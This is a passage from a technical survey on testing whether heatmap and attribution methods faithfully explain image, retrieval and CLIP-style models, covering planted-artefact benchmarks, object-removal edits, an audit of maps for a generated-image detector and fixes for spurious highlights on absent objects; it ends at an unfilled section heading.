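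In some BAM images, the pasted object goes with a particular scene label, and maps for the scene network are supposed to highlight the object. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network can name the scene from the background and ignore the object. They found the same flaw in a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched their labels. Every map was supposed to highlight the background, but a perfect correlation between a feature and a label does not show that the network uses the feature. A network trained on those pictures did well with the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

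Zhou and colleagues edit a dataset so that a network needs an added artefact, such as a watermark, to predict the labels accurately. They take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. They then add the artefact to the pictures whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$ the birds carry no information about the label, so a network that labels 95% of new pictures correctly must be using the artefact.

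They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, each on a pair of similar species and one of five artefacts: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, a brightness change or a shift in hue, each confined to part of the picture. About 70 of the networks passed 95% accuracy. For those, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of attribution that fell in the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|M_i|}{\sum_i|M_i|}$$

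A correct map should score close to 100%, and a random one should score the percentage of the picture that the region covers. The methods tested were gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for partly hidden pictures) and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values). SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture. That is only about halfway between a random score and a perfect one, and the results varied widely between artefacts.

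The target of 100% is slightly too strict. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the output is on, so the bird can still change the logit without changing the decision. If the watermark contributes 8 and the background 1, the network can be right every time even though a faithful map assigns only 89% of the attribution to the watermark. This could account for a score of 90%, but hardly for one of 69%.

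The maps were also poor at showing that something was missing. Only the positive pictures had a watermark, so a network could give the negative label because a corner was empty. A map for that decision should highlight the empty corner, but the methods usually detected a watermark better than its absence. Because a network can rely on what is missing, Zhou and colleagues count every region that any version of the edit could alter when they score a map. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network may decide by looking only at the top. Scoring only the bottom for negative pictures would mark a correct map as wrong.

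Further experiments followed the networks through training and varied how visible the artefacts were. The artefact's share of attribution should rise as a network comes to depend on it, but it did so consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also did better on watermarks that were easier to see, although analysts most need maps for artefacts that nobody would otherwise notice.

They also raised $r$ so that the birds carried some information. For a network with perfect accuracy, the Shapley value gives the altered region a share of at least $1.5-r$, so the region should still get at least 70% when the birds are 80% reliable ($r=0.8$). SHAP is meant to approximate the Shapley value, but it followed the expected decline for watermarks and not for the other artefacts.

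A useful test before applying a method to a real model is to train another model that must depend on a known artefact and check whether the method finds it. Missing the artefact is a strong warning against trusting the method, but finding it is weaker evidence that the method works, since the real model may depend on something harder to detect than a watermark.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth released in 2023, gives finer control but is less realistic. It contains computer-generated cartoon birds with removable parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, which leaves no hole to fill, and the fall in the classifier's output measures how much it used the beak. The analyst can then compare each part's measured effect with its share of the map. Zhou and colleagues' design fixes only the region that must matter, but it works on photographs.

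### Planting a patch in a page

*Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard, 2025) adds the evidence at test time instead. It studies ColPali and ColQwen, two vision-language models that find documents by matching a query to page images, and Gemma-3, which was not trained specifically for search. ColPali provides heatmaps showing how similar each patch of the page is to each word of the query.

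These maps are closer to the model's output than a patch-text similarity map is in CLIP. If $q_i$ are the query's vectors and $d_j$ the vectors of the page's patches, ColPali scores a page by

$$S=\sum_i\max_j\;q_i\cdot d_j$$

The score directly uses the best-matching patch for each part of the query. But each patch's vector also contains information from the rest of the page, so the evidence may lie outside that patch.

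To see how often that matters, Zimmermann and Boussard made pages divided into a grid, with one special patch that they moved through every position. In the easiest version, the patch is black on a white page. The harder versions put a word in the patch, then a different word in all the other patches, and finally filler text around it. The map succeeds if its highest point is on the special patch.

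The highest point on ColPali's map never landed on the black patch, though the patch usually ranked near the top. The map was also odd in an O-shaped area near the bottom left. Zimmermann and Boussard traced this to the image encoder, so it was not simply a fault in how the software drew the map. ColQwen's results depended on where the patch was, with a gradient of similarity towards the bottom left. Accuracy improved as the pages looked more like real documents, and the two search models did best on pages full of text.

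Replacing an unrelated distractor word with a related one also changed the special patch's rank, which runs from 0 at the top to near 1 at the bottom. The rank worsened by 0.03 for ColPali and 0.09 for ColQwen but improved by 0.14 for Gemma-3. Each set had only ten pairs of words, so these differences are tentative.

The test measures which area the map highlights, but not whether the score depended on the planted patch. If information from a black square has spread to a neighbouring patch's vector, a map that highlights the neighbour correctly describes the last step of the calculation but misleads someone looking at the page. Blanking the square and measuring how far the score falls would distinguish this case from one in which the model ignored the square. Both cases are failures for a person who wants to know which line of a contract matched a query.

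### An audit of heatmaps for an image detector

The largest test of this kind on edited photographs is the July 2026 audit by Kuturin and colleagues. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which image generators can now forge. Moderators need a reason to reject a photograph, so the audit tests whether a heatmap can provide one.

The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs, and an early version of the detector had largely learned to tell the two formats apart. When Kuturin and colleagues converted the generated pictures to WebP, the detector's score for ranking generated pictures above real ones fell from 0.9999 to 0.7254, where 1 is perfect. They first repaired the training data by converting only the generated pictures. The new detector learned to recognise the conversion, so it gave original generated files a median probability of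 0.0004 of being generated. Putting both real and generated pictures through the same final conversion worked much better. They tested heatmaps on the detectors from both repairs.

The study had 368 photographs in which an AI tool had inserted an object or repainted a region, each with a mask. The main run used 200 of these and 60 fully generated pictures. It compared 17 maps (15 from real methods, plus a centred blob and an edge map) with a random map by blurring the highlighted regions in order and computing AOPC, the mean fall in output.

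Twelve of those 15 beat the random map on edited pictures, and eight did on generated ones. The table shows a selection. An asterisk means the 95% interval for the difference from the random map excludes zero.

| Map | AOPC advantage, edited | AOPC advantage, generated | Average precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177* | +0.106* | too few maps | too few maps |
| Occlusion | +0.176* | +0.113* | 0.256 | 0.605 |
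| Attention rollout | +0.159* | +0.078* | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155* | +0.059* | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128* | +0.069* | 0.197 | 0.300 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119* | +0.069* | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 | +0.015 | 0.164 | 0.080 |
| Centred blob | +0.037 | −0.058* | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 0.650 |

The region ensemble, Kuturin and colleagues' own method, combines three maps over connected groups of similar pixels. None of the three Grad-CAM variants in the audit, including LayerCAM, beat the random map on either kind of picture.

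RISE has the best AOPC on edited pictures, although almost none of its maps contained positive values. AOPC depends only on how a map ranks the regions, not on the sign of their values. When the detector's logit is negative for nearly every masked copy, RISE's averages are negative too, but the least negative regions can still be the right ones to remove first. Only five of RISE's maps could be scored against the edit masks, too few to rank it on that measure.

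Rollout's third place is a reason to be cautious about the whole test. Kuturin and colleagues built the detector by training a small classifier on top of a general-purpose image encoder, which they left unchanged. Rollout does not depend on the target output, so it would give the same map if the classifier had been trained for a different task, yet it beat the random map by 0.159. This result shows that the encoder's attention tends to fall on regions whose removal affects this detector, but it cannot explain why the detector classified a particular image as generated.

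Occlusion may also have had an advantage, because the audit used blur both to make its map and to test it.

The methods ranked differently when scored by agreement with the edit masks. The region ensemble's average precision was 0.466, against 0.462 for a blob that never changes, and their intervals overlapped almost completely. In the pointing game, the edge map scored 0.650, higher than every method that had enough usable maps. Occlusion had lower average precision than both controls, but it was nearly the best at finding regions that affected the output.

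The size of the edits explains part of the blob's success, because an edit that fills much of the frame almost has to include the centre. The ensemble scored higher on the 58 small edits in this run (0.336 against the blob's 0.290), but the blob scored higher on the eight largest (0.925 against 0.743). An average over all sizes therefore depends on how many large edits the test set contains.

These figures include pictures that the detector got wrong. It recognised only 75 of the 200 edited pictures, so the other 125 had no correct alarm to explain. When Kuturin and colleagues scored those 125 as zero, the ensemble's average precision fell from 0.466 to 0.200. The lower figure is more relevant to a moderator, who needs both a correct alarm and a useful map.

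A programming mistake also affected an earlier set of scores. The detector receives only a central square of each photograph, but the scoring code stretched the map over the whole frame. Aligning the maps with the square raised the ensemble's average precision from 0.398 to 0.489 in a run on all 368 edits. Because misalignment can make a correct map score poorly, it is worth checking for first when scoring maps against masks.

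### When the detector or the fill changes

The detector from the first repair classified 96 of 100 edited pictures as real. On those pictures, no map beat the random one. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of maps is a property of the detector, and that the earlier run mostly measured maps of an output that was negative almost everywhere. If a detector finds no sign of editing, removing the edited region removes little evidence.

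The two runs do not contradict each other, however. Occlusion's advantage on the first detector was −0.18, with an interval from −0.57 to +0.23, which contains the +0.176 measured in the later run. The first run was too imprecise to detect an advantage of that size, so it does not show that the maps were worthless on that detector. It illustrates why confirming that the output moved comes before comparing maps.

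On the same first detector, Kuturin and colleagues changed the fill from blur to the mean colour. The advantage of the map they built by blurring one group of similar pixels at a time went from −0.755 to +2.359, and the signs for their other two region maps also reversed. The centred blob reversed too, from −0.761 to +1.412, which suggests that the reversals reflect a change in the test more than the quality of the methods. None of the intervals for the mean-colour fill excluded zero. A few pictures produced most of the +2.359 average, and that map beat the random one on only 53 of 120 pictures. The reversal is a good reason to use more than one fill, but weak evidence that any of these maps is better with either fill. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the better detector, so the results for that detector hold only for blur.

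### What generative editors change by mistake

All of this assumes that the mask marks what changed. In the audit, it marks what the tool was asked to change. When Kuturin and colleagues compared the pictures pixel by pixel, the tools differed enormously:

| Editing tool | Pictures | Median share of the changed area outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 183 | 34.5% |
| FLUX | 135 | 1.14% |
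| Bria | 50 | 0.19% |

In 37 pictures, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside, and 15 were effectively new versions of the whole frame. A map that highlights the area outside the mask in such a picture may be right, but scoring it against the mask would count it as wrong. The comparison does not rank the tools fairly, because GPT Image 2 inserted objects while the other two repainted a marked region. GPT Image 2 also made most of the small edits, so results for small edits largely reflect that tool.

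Software can prevent changes outside the mask by copying only the masked pixels into the original and saving the result without compression. Kuturin and colleagues planned to require this, but the set they assembled from existing collections did not meet the requirement. Copying only the masked pixels can also make the scene inconsistent, because objects affect their surroundings. A removed lamp leaves its glow on the wall and its glare on the table, and an added dog has no shadow beyond the edge of the mask. If a removed object's shadow stays, so does some of the evidence for the object. The analyst has to decide whether to edit the object alone or its effects as well, and draw the mask to match.

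The effects of the editor itself are harder to remove. A generative model leaves faint statistical traces in what it paints, and a detector of generated images relies on those traces. Kuturin and colleagues therefore could not use a diffusion model to fill the holes in their deletion test, because every fill would have added new evidence of generation. An ordinary classifier is probably less sensitive to such traces, but it will react to whatever the editor puts in the object's place. Removing a dog from a sofa may add a cushion, and the change in output then reflects both the missing dog and the new cushion.

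A placebo edit helps measure these effects. The analyst uses the same tool to repaint a patch of empty wall or grass of about the same size, without changing what it shows. If the output changes almost as much as it did when the dog was removed, the dog's absence cannot be the main explanation.

### Checking the edits before using them

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, give the more thorough account of how to accept or reject edits. Their method, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, removes one object at a time and measures how much a model's description of the scene changes. A language model lists the objects, a segmentation model outlines them, and the image editor Nano Banana 2 paints them out. The model under test then describes each version five times. If $e_j$ and $e'_k$ are vectors that represent the meaning of the descriptions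 before and after, the object's score is

$$\mathrm{CSS}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(e_j,e'_k)$$

with $N=5$. Two descriptions of the same picture also differ a little, so the score is above zero even without an edit. It is more useful for ranking the objects in one scene than as an absolute amount.

Before editing, the software merged nearby masks with the same label, so that a group of candles counted as one object, and deleted duplicates. It discarded any mask that covered more than 30% of the picture, since a large hole would leave too much for the editing software to fill in, and slightly enlarged the rest to cover the object's edges. After editing, two of 14 annotators compared each edited picture with the original and reported whether the object was gone. If either answered no, the researchers reviewed the picture and threw out failed removals. They kept a scene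 only if it had at least three good edits, which left 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions.

The annotators' question covered the target object but not the rest of the picture. In one example, removing a television also removed the pink light that its LEDs cast on the wall. Wen and colleagues therefore measured how well the area outside the mask was preserved, and found that this was only weakly correlated with mask size (−0.166). The main results held when they repeated all the removals with MAT, an older editor that works differently, and when they replaced the model that compares descriptions.

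The researchers collected 16,603 descriptions from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while 19 vision-language models agreed with people in 57% to 65% of scenes. The models' descriptions depended more on large objects and less on people in the scene. Changes outside the mask affected people and nearly all the models to a similar degree, which supports this comparison but does not establish that each description changed only because of the missing object.

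Wen and colleagues also used the removals to test heatmaps for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B. They combined the maps for all the words in a description by taking the highest value at each point, then scored each object by the highest value inside its mask. The rank correlation between these scores and the removal scores was −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for AGCAM, a related method for transformers.

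These results are poor, and the negative sign is odd because a map with no connection to the model would average about zero. Taking the maximum twice may be partly responsible, because one stray bright point during any word, even "the", can decide an object's score. The comparison is also inexact because the maps explain the probabilities of individual words, while the removals measure a change in the meaning of a whole sentence. The result is good evidence against using these combined maps to decide which objects matter to a description, but weaker evidence against a map for a single word.

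An object can also matter even when removing it changes little. When the rod was removed from a picture with fishing equipment, people described the scene quite differently, but models often inferred from the surroundings what had been there. The remaining equipment supplied redundant evidence, so the rod's low score does not mean that the models did not use it in the original picture.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects from street scenes to study Alpamayo 1, a model that plans a car's path from camera pictures. Their dataset, Counter-nuScenes, has 3,062 removals in 210 scenes. For each removal, they measured how far the average of the model's proposed paths moved. Removing a bus moved it by a mean of 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. As it should, removing a red light had more effect (0.76 metres) than removing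 a green one (0.23 metres).

They refined the masks to keep them within each object's boundary, chose an editor that fills the gap with realistic background, and ran the model with three random seeds. They describe no check of the edited pictures like the one in the scene-description study. The inputs were also unusual before editing, because the experiment blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still picture, and realistic editing cannot correct this.

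The most informative check was comparing three runs with different seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank in their scene, and an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. With about 15 objects per scene, it would vary by seven places or more if the rankings were unrelated. The rankings are therefore somewhat informative, but they don't reliably identify the most important object, which in one scene was ranked as a tennis racket. Averages for a whole class, such as red traffic lights, are more believable because they combine many removals, though larger objects tended to have larger effects.

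Panda and colleagues compared the image encoder's features at the removed object's position before and after the edit, using one minus the cosine similarity. The values were negative and about $10^{-7}$ in size for every type of object, which they interpret as a sign that the repainted region is more consistent than the original. But one minus a cosine cannot be negative. Negative values this small are probably rounding error, which would mean that the compared features were practically identical. Replacing a bus with empty road should change the features far more, so the comparison was most likely faulty. Before attributing any change in the path to a missing object, it would be worth confirming that the encoder received the edited picture.

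## Asking an image-text encoder about an object that is not there

An absent-object query avoids the problems of repainting a scene because only the text changes. The analyst compares a map for an object in the photograph with a map for an absent one. It also helps to record both similarity scores and draw the maps on the same colour scale.

In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a photograph of a horse and a dog. They queried "dog", "horse" and "sheep" with five methods: Grad-CAM, LeGrad, Chefer and colleagues' method, AttentionCAM (a last-layer relative of Chefer and colleagues' method), and DAAM, which uses attention inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. The standard maps for "sheep" still highlighted parts of the picture. A photograph of a giraffe and a zebra also produced highlights for "bird", so the absent object does not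 have to resemble the ones in the picture.

They then used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, turned each map into a mask, and measured its mean IoU with the outline of the object in the photograph. Over nine combinations of method and model, the average was 48.20 out of 100 when the query named that object and 40.12 when it named an absent one. The second figure overstates how much the maps still highlighted the object that was present, because mean IoU usually averages the overlap for the object and for the background. If an object fills 40% of the picture, a blank map scores 0 for the object and 60 for the background, or 30 overall.

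### Why one word's map contains another's

The explanation that Bilgiç and colleagues propose starts from the text vectors. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The second vector splits into a part that points along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$F_B=\cos\theta\,F_A+F_{B\perp A}$$

Suppose the attribution method is linear in the text vector, so that the map for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their maps. Then the maps split in the same way:

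$$M_B=\cos\theta\,M_A+M_{B\perp A}$$

The map for "sheep" therefore contains a faded copy of the map for "dog", which they call a ghost signal. To see how strong this signal could be, they computed the cosines between the text vectors of all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Across the 499,500 pairs, the mean was 0.5925 and the lowest value was 0.0967, so no two vectors were at right angles.

With the mean cosine, a patch that scores 1.00 for "dog" contributes 0.59 to the map for "sheep". In this example, the dog map and the remainder are made up:

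| Patch | Map for "dog" | Ghost signal | Remainder | Map for "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.59 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| Horse | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The ghost signal accounts for the highlight on the dog but for little of the highlight on the horse. The part of the text vector at right angles to the shared part could also have cancelled the ghost signal. At a cosine of 0.59, this part has a length of $\sqrt{1-0.5925^2}=0.81$, so it is longer than the shared part. If its contribution on the dog were −0.59, the dog would go dark in the map for "sheep". The equation therefore shows only that the two maps share a term, and they need not look alike.

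When a picture contains several objects, the map for an absent object includes a fraction of the map for each object present. If the cosine between any two of "dog", "horse" and "sheep" were 0.59, the map for "sheep" would be 0.37 times the dog map plus 0.37 times the horse map plus a remainder.

Bilgiç and colleagues correlated the cosine between two words' text vectors with the amount of highlighting for the absent word. The correlation was positive for all five methods but ranged only from 0.18 for Chefer and colleagues' method to 0.35 for Grad-CAM, so the cosine accounts for about 3% to 12% of the variation. The researchers argue that the text vectors alone can predict how severe the problem will be, but they would predict it poorly for most individual pictures.

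A mean cosine of 0.59 over arbitrary pairs also suggests that much of what the vectors share has little to do with meaning. If every pair had exactly that cosine, all the name vectors would share a component of length 0.77, which would add the same pattern to the maps for "sheep" and "submarine". CLIP Surgery, an earlier remedy described in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), uses a similar idea. It averages CLIP's features over many class names and subtracts the average from each map. Names with high scores get more weight because they cause false highlights in the maps for other names.

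The derivation is exact only for a linear method. Chefer and colleagues' method sets negative values to zero in each layer's matrix and multiplies the matrices together. AttentionCAM also removes negative values, and DAAM passes its scores through a softmax. The formula that Bilgiç and colleagues use for Grad-CAM is linear, but it omits the final ReLU in Selvaraju and colleagues' version. A ghost signal of 0.59 and a remainder of −0.70 sum to −0.11, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the ghost does not appear in the map.

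They reply that a curved function is nearly linear over short distances and that their changes to the text vector are small. That is doubtful at the cosines they report, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.59 are 0.90 apart, and removing the shared part from one of them and rescaling it to length 1 moves it by 0.62. The derivation gives a plausible mechanism for these methods, but experiments are needed to show how much it matters.

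### The encoder's score has the same leak

CLIP's similarity score is itself linear in the text vector. With the image vector $F_I$ also scaled to length 1, the score for "sheep" is

$$S(I,B)=\cos\theta\,S(I,A)+F_I\cdot F_{B\perp A}$$

This equation is exact. If the picture scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.21 for "sheep", then 0.16 of the "sheep" score comes from the direction that the two words share. A faithful map has to show which pixels produced the 0.21, and the dog's pixels are an obvious candidate. The highlight that Bilgiç and colleagues call a hallucination may then be a correct explanation of a score that does not separate dogs from sheep well.

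In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) write CLIP's score as a sum of contributions from each image patch through each attention head, plus a residual for the rest of the network. Each contribution is an inner product with the text vector, so any overlap between the vectors for two words appears in the patch contributions before a heatmap is drawn. The breakdown ignores indirect effects, such as an early layer changing what a later one does.

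Their experiments give direct evidence that the encoder is often at fault. They chose parts that usually go with a class, such as a bird's beak or a building's arch, and compared CLIP's scores for pictures with and without the part:

| Dataset | Part present | Part absent, same class | Part absent, another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
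| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The score depended much more on the class than on whether the part was visible. In 40% to 50% of the comparisons, the pictures without the part had the higher average score. Those pictures included many more close-ups, which may have raised their scores. Even so, if CLIP scores "beak" as highly as usual when a bird's beak is out of sight, a map that highlights the rest of the bird is probably showing what the score was based on.

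Encoders make similar errors with whole captions. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) gave encoders photographs, each with its true caption and 27 altered ones. GPT-4 had added one to three absent objects to 21 of the altered captions and had removed objects or changed details in the other six. Guessing would pick the true caption 3.6% of the time. ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP most common in generative models, ranked it first for 19.0% of the pictures, and the best SigLIP model did so for 39.6%. Part of this failure is not about absent objects, though, because a caption that only omits an object is still true.

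The image vector may contain more information than these figures suggest. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, scored each noun in a caption separately and averaged those scores with the score for the whole caption. This raised accuracy on the COCO photographs from 22.6% to 62.2% without any training. The image vectors were the same in both cases, so the whole-caption score had missed information in them. A single-noun query is therefore a fairer test of what an encoder can detect than a long caption, though many answers were still wrong at 62.2% accuracy.

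### Which of the two is wrong

To find out whether the map or the encoder is at fault for a particular picture, one can remove the highlighted dog and compute the score for "sheep" again. With made-up scores, the two possibilities look like this:

| Picture | Score for "dog" | "Sheep", if the map is faithful | "Sheep", if the map is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Dog painted out | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
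| Equal area of grass painted out | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If the score for "sheep" falls when the dog is removed, the map was correct to highlight the dog, because the dog was raising the score for the wrong animal. If the score stays at 0.21, the highlight came from the attribution method, unless the horse supplies the same evidence. Removing the horse alone, and then both animals together, would help rule that out.

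Scoring the image against a few unrelated words as well makes the result easier to interpret. Removing the dog may lower the score for "submarine" as much as the score for "sheep", perhaps because the picture now looks less like an ordinary captioned photograph. The map for "sheep" would still be faithful to the raw score, but the dog would not be evidence for sheep in particular. If the score for "sheep" falls much more than the score for "submarine", the encoder is probably responding to something dogs and sheep share, such as fur or four legs.

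*Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, describes a method that makes a similar measurement without repainting anything. It groups image patches with similar vectors into seven clusters. For each cluster, it stops CLIP's class token from attending to those patches and records how far the similarity score falls. When pixels were removed from ImageNet images in the order given by the resulting map, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, the next best method.

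When the query names an absent object, the raw drops in score are more useful than the finished map. The method divides each cluster's drop by the sum of all the drops, so a word whose score hardly depends on any region can still get a vivid map. It is also unclear how completely the method removes a region. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention in every layer, but the supplement describes blocking it only in the last layer, when other patches may already contain information from that region.

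### Taking the shared part out of the query

Bilgiç and colleagues treat the highlight as a fault to remove. Their remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, changes the text vector before the attribution method uses it:

1. Make a list of concepts related to the query. In the main version, the language model Gemini 3 Flash supplies 40 for each class: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, five broader categories and five subtypes.
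2. Drop any concept whose cosine with the query is above a chosen limit, because removing a near-synonym would remove the query's own meaning.
3. Find the concept that overlaps most with the query vector, and subtract the part of the query that points along it.
4. Find the concept that overlaps most with what is left. Subtract from the original query everything that the chosen concepts can express together, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
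5. Scale the remaining vector back to length 1 and compute the map with it.

The result is at right angles to every chosen concept. In the earlier example, suppose "dog" is the only concept on the list for "sheep". For a linear method, the new map is the remainder divided by 0.81. The dog's score drops from 0.49 to −0.12, but the horse still scores 0.37 and is now the brightest patch. Adding "horse" to the list should help, but whoever writes the list has to think of including it.

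Bilgiç and colleagues state that the method removes ghost signals by construction. This is true of the term $\cos\theta\,M_A$, but the map may still highlight the dog. The features of a dog in a photograph do not point exactly along the text vector for "dog", so they can still overlap with the altered query.

The altered query also asks the encoder a different question. With "dog" removed, the map no longer explains the score of 0.21 for "sheep". It explains

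$$\frac{S(I,\text{sheep})-0.59\,S(I,\text{dog})}{0.81}$$

which is about 0.06 with the scores above. Like the class differences discussed earlier, this is a contrastive target, and it can be useful for finding out what supports "sheep" beyond anything that "dog" would explain. But suppose a photo library uses CLIP to search for sheep and returns this picture. The search used the original score. If the dog produced that score, the original map reveals the problem and the altered map hides it.

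### What the altered query improved

The main measure in these experiments, AUROC, combines two tasks. It is the chance, in percent, that a random pixel on the object in the map for the correct name scores higher than a second random pixel, which comes either from the background of that map or from anywhere in the map for an absent name. Chance level is 50. If the object fills 40% of the picture, more than a third of the comparisons involve only the map for the correct name. Better maps of present objects can therefore raise AUROC even if the maps for absent ones stay the same.

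These are the averages on the ImageNet photographs with the Gemini lists:

| Measure | Original query | Altered query |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 70.65 | 75.52 |
| Overlap, object present | 48.20 | 51.61 |
| Overlap, object absent | 40.12 | 40.27 |

The overlap for present objects rose in all nine combinations of method and model. For absent objects, it fell in five and rose in four, and the average hardly changed. This would be surprising if the method worked mainly by suppressing ghost signals. The measure may miss some of the effect, because a map can become fainter while keeping its shape. Still, when measured by where the highlights fall, most of the average gain came from present objects.

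The gains in AUROC were also uneven. AttentionCAM on CLIP started near chance, at 52.68, and rose to 67.73, while LeGrad on SigLIP rose only from 74.42 to 74.73. When the lists contained the other ImageNet class names instead of Gemini's suggestions, LeGrad's AUROC fell from 79.60 to 77.47 on CLIP and from 74.42 to 70.82 on SigLIP. An analyst who already uses one of the better methods can expect a smaller gain, and a poor list may make the results worse.

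Bilgiç and colleagues used 20 pictures to search for the settings that most widened the gap between present and absent objects. One setting was the threshold that turns a map into a mask. This threshold changes across the four kinds of list, but the overlap scores for the original query are nearly always identical, so it seems they tuned the threshold only for the altered query. Some of the gain in overlap could come from that tuning. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so its improvement is more convincing.

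Results were similar on COCO photographs, which often contain several objects. With the Gemini lists, average AUROC rose from 76.53 to 81.00, but the overlap for absent objects got slightly worse, rising by 1.38 points. On LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, a larger version of CLIP, AUROC with LeGrad rose only from 73.72 to 73.91.

They also ran deletion and insertion tests on CLIP, using the altered query to make the map and the original query to score the picture. The difference between the insertion and deletion areas grew from 0.59 to 2.60 for AttentionCAM and from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM, and stayed at about 6.6 for LeGrad. So changing the query did not make the maps worse at explaining the original classification, and sometimes made them better. These tests concern how CLIP classifies the picture, so they do not show whether the dog raised the score for "sheep".

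A study with 200 people tested whether the altered maps are easier to read. It used 50 photographs, each with at least two kinds of object, and 1,500 heatmaps. Participants saw a heatmap without its query and answered "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" by choosing one of two objects in the picture or "None of them". They rated their confidence, learned the right answer, and then rated how well the heatmap had conveyed it. Accuracy, confidence and trust were all significantly higher with the altered query ($p<0.001$).

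The set-up favoured the altered maps. The lists contained only the two objects in the picture and one absent object, so the method could remove from each query exactly what it shared with the other possible answers. An analyst with an unfamiliar photograph could not do this as precisely. A map also scored well if it revealed which word produced it, so a program that outlined the named object, and left the picture blank if the object was missing, would get a perfect result without explaining CLIP.

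### Finding the unsupported word

An attribution method can also divide the score for a whole caption among its words, rather than mapping the image for one word at a time. A word that lowers the score may be the one that the picture does not support. The usual test is FOIL, a 2017 dataset that predates CLIP. It contains captions of COCO photographs in which one noun has been replaced with a similar one, such as "car" with "bicycle", and the method has to find the replacement.

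Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, adapted Chefer and colleagues' method for this purpose and called the result CLIP4DM. They apply it to the text encoder and make two changes. First, they keep the negative products of attention and gradient, which the original sets to zero. Second, they average the last three layers instead of multiplying the layers together, since a product of two negative numbers would turn positive and confuse the result. If $A^h_l$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, the relevance of the words is

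$$R=\operatorname{mean}_{l,h}\big(\nabla A^h_l\odot A^h_l\big)$$

using the row for the token whose vector represents the whole caption. A word whose score falls below a small negative threshold counts as unsupported. In one example, the method picks out "snowboard" in "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope".

When the method had to name one wrong word per caption, its accuracy depended heavily on the kind of mistake:

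| Test | CLIP4DM, small CLIP | CLIP4DM, large CLIP | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 73.2% | 83.6% | 40.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL | 60.3% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| HAT | 19.3% | 34.8% | 20.3% |

ALOHa is a slower method that combines an object detector, a language model and reference captions. The nocaps-FOIL test includes objects outside COCO's categories. HAT has 400 model-written captions in which people marked the errors, and is the closest of the three to ordinary use. Finding a wrong word in about a third of those captions is better than the alternative but far from reliable.

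Overlap between text vectors should do the most harm when a noun is replaced with a similar one. The good FOIL results therefore show that CLIP can often identify which of two related words fits the picture less well, even when both have high scores. The method is much weaker on other kinds of words. On prompts for image generators, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.39 for nouns, 0.18 for prepositions and similar words, and 0.13 for numbers. Nam and colleagues also found that it missed errors about backgrounds and small objects.

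High accuracy here does not establish that the word scores are faithful. A more direct test is to delete each word in turn and see which deletion raises the similarity most. On nocaps-FOIL, this correctly identified the wrong word in 56.6% of captions, against 71.6% for CLIP4DM, although the paper's text describes deletion as the better method. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical caption, which may explain part of the gap. The gradient scores may also detect errors well without accurately measuring each word's effect on the similarity. That would be enough for checking captions but not for explaining CLIP's score.

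The method is easiest to misread when the caption is correct. The FOIL test requires it to flag a word in every caption, and in one correct caption it flagged the full stop. Outside that test, the threshold allows it to flag none, but the analyst should still replace any word it flags and check that the score rises.

### When the background supports the wrong word

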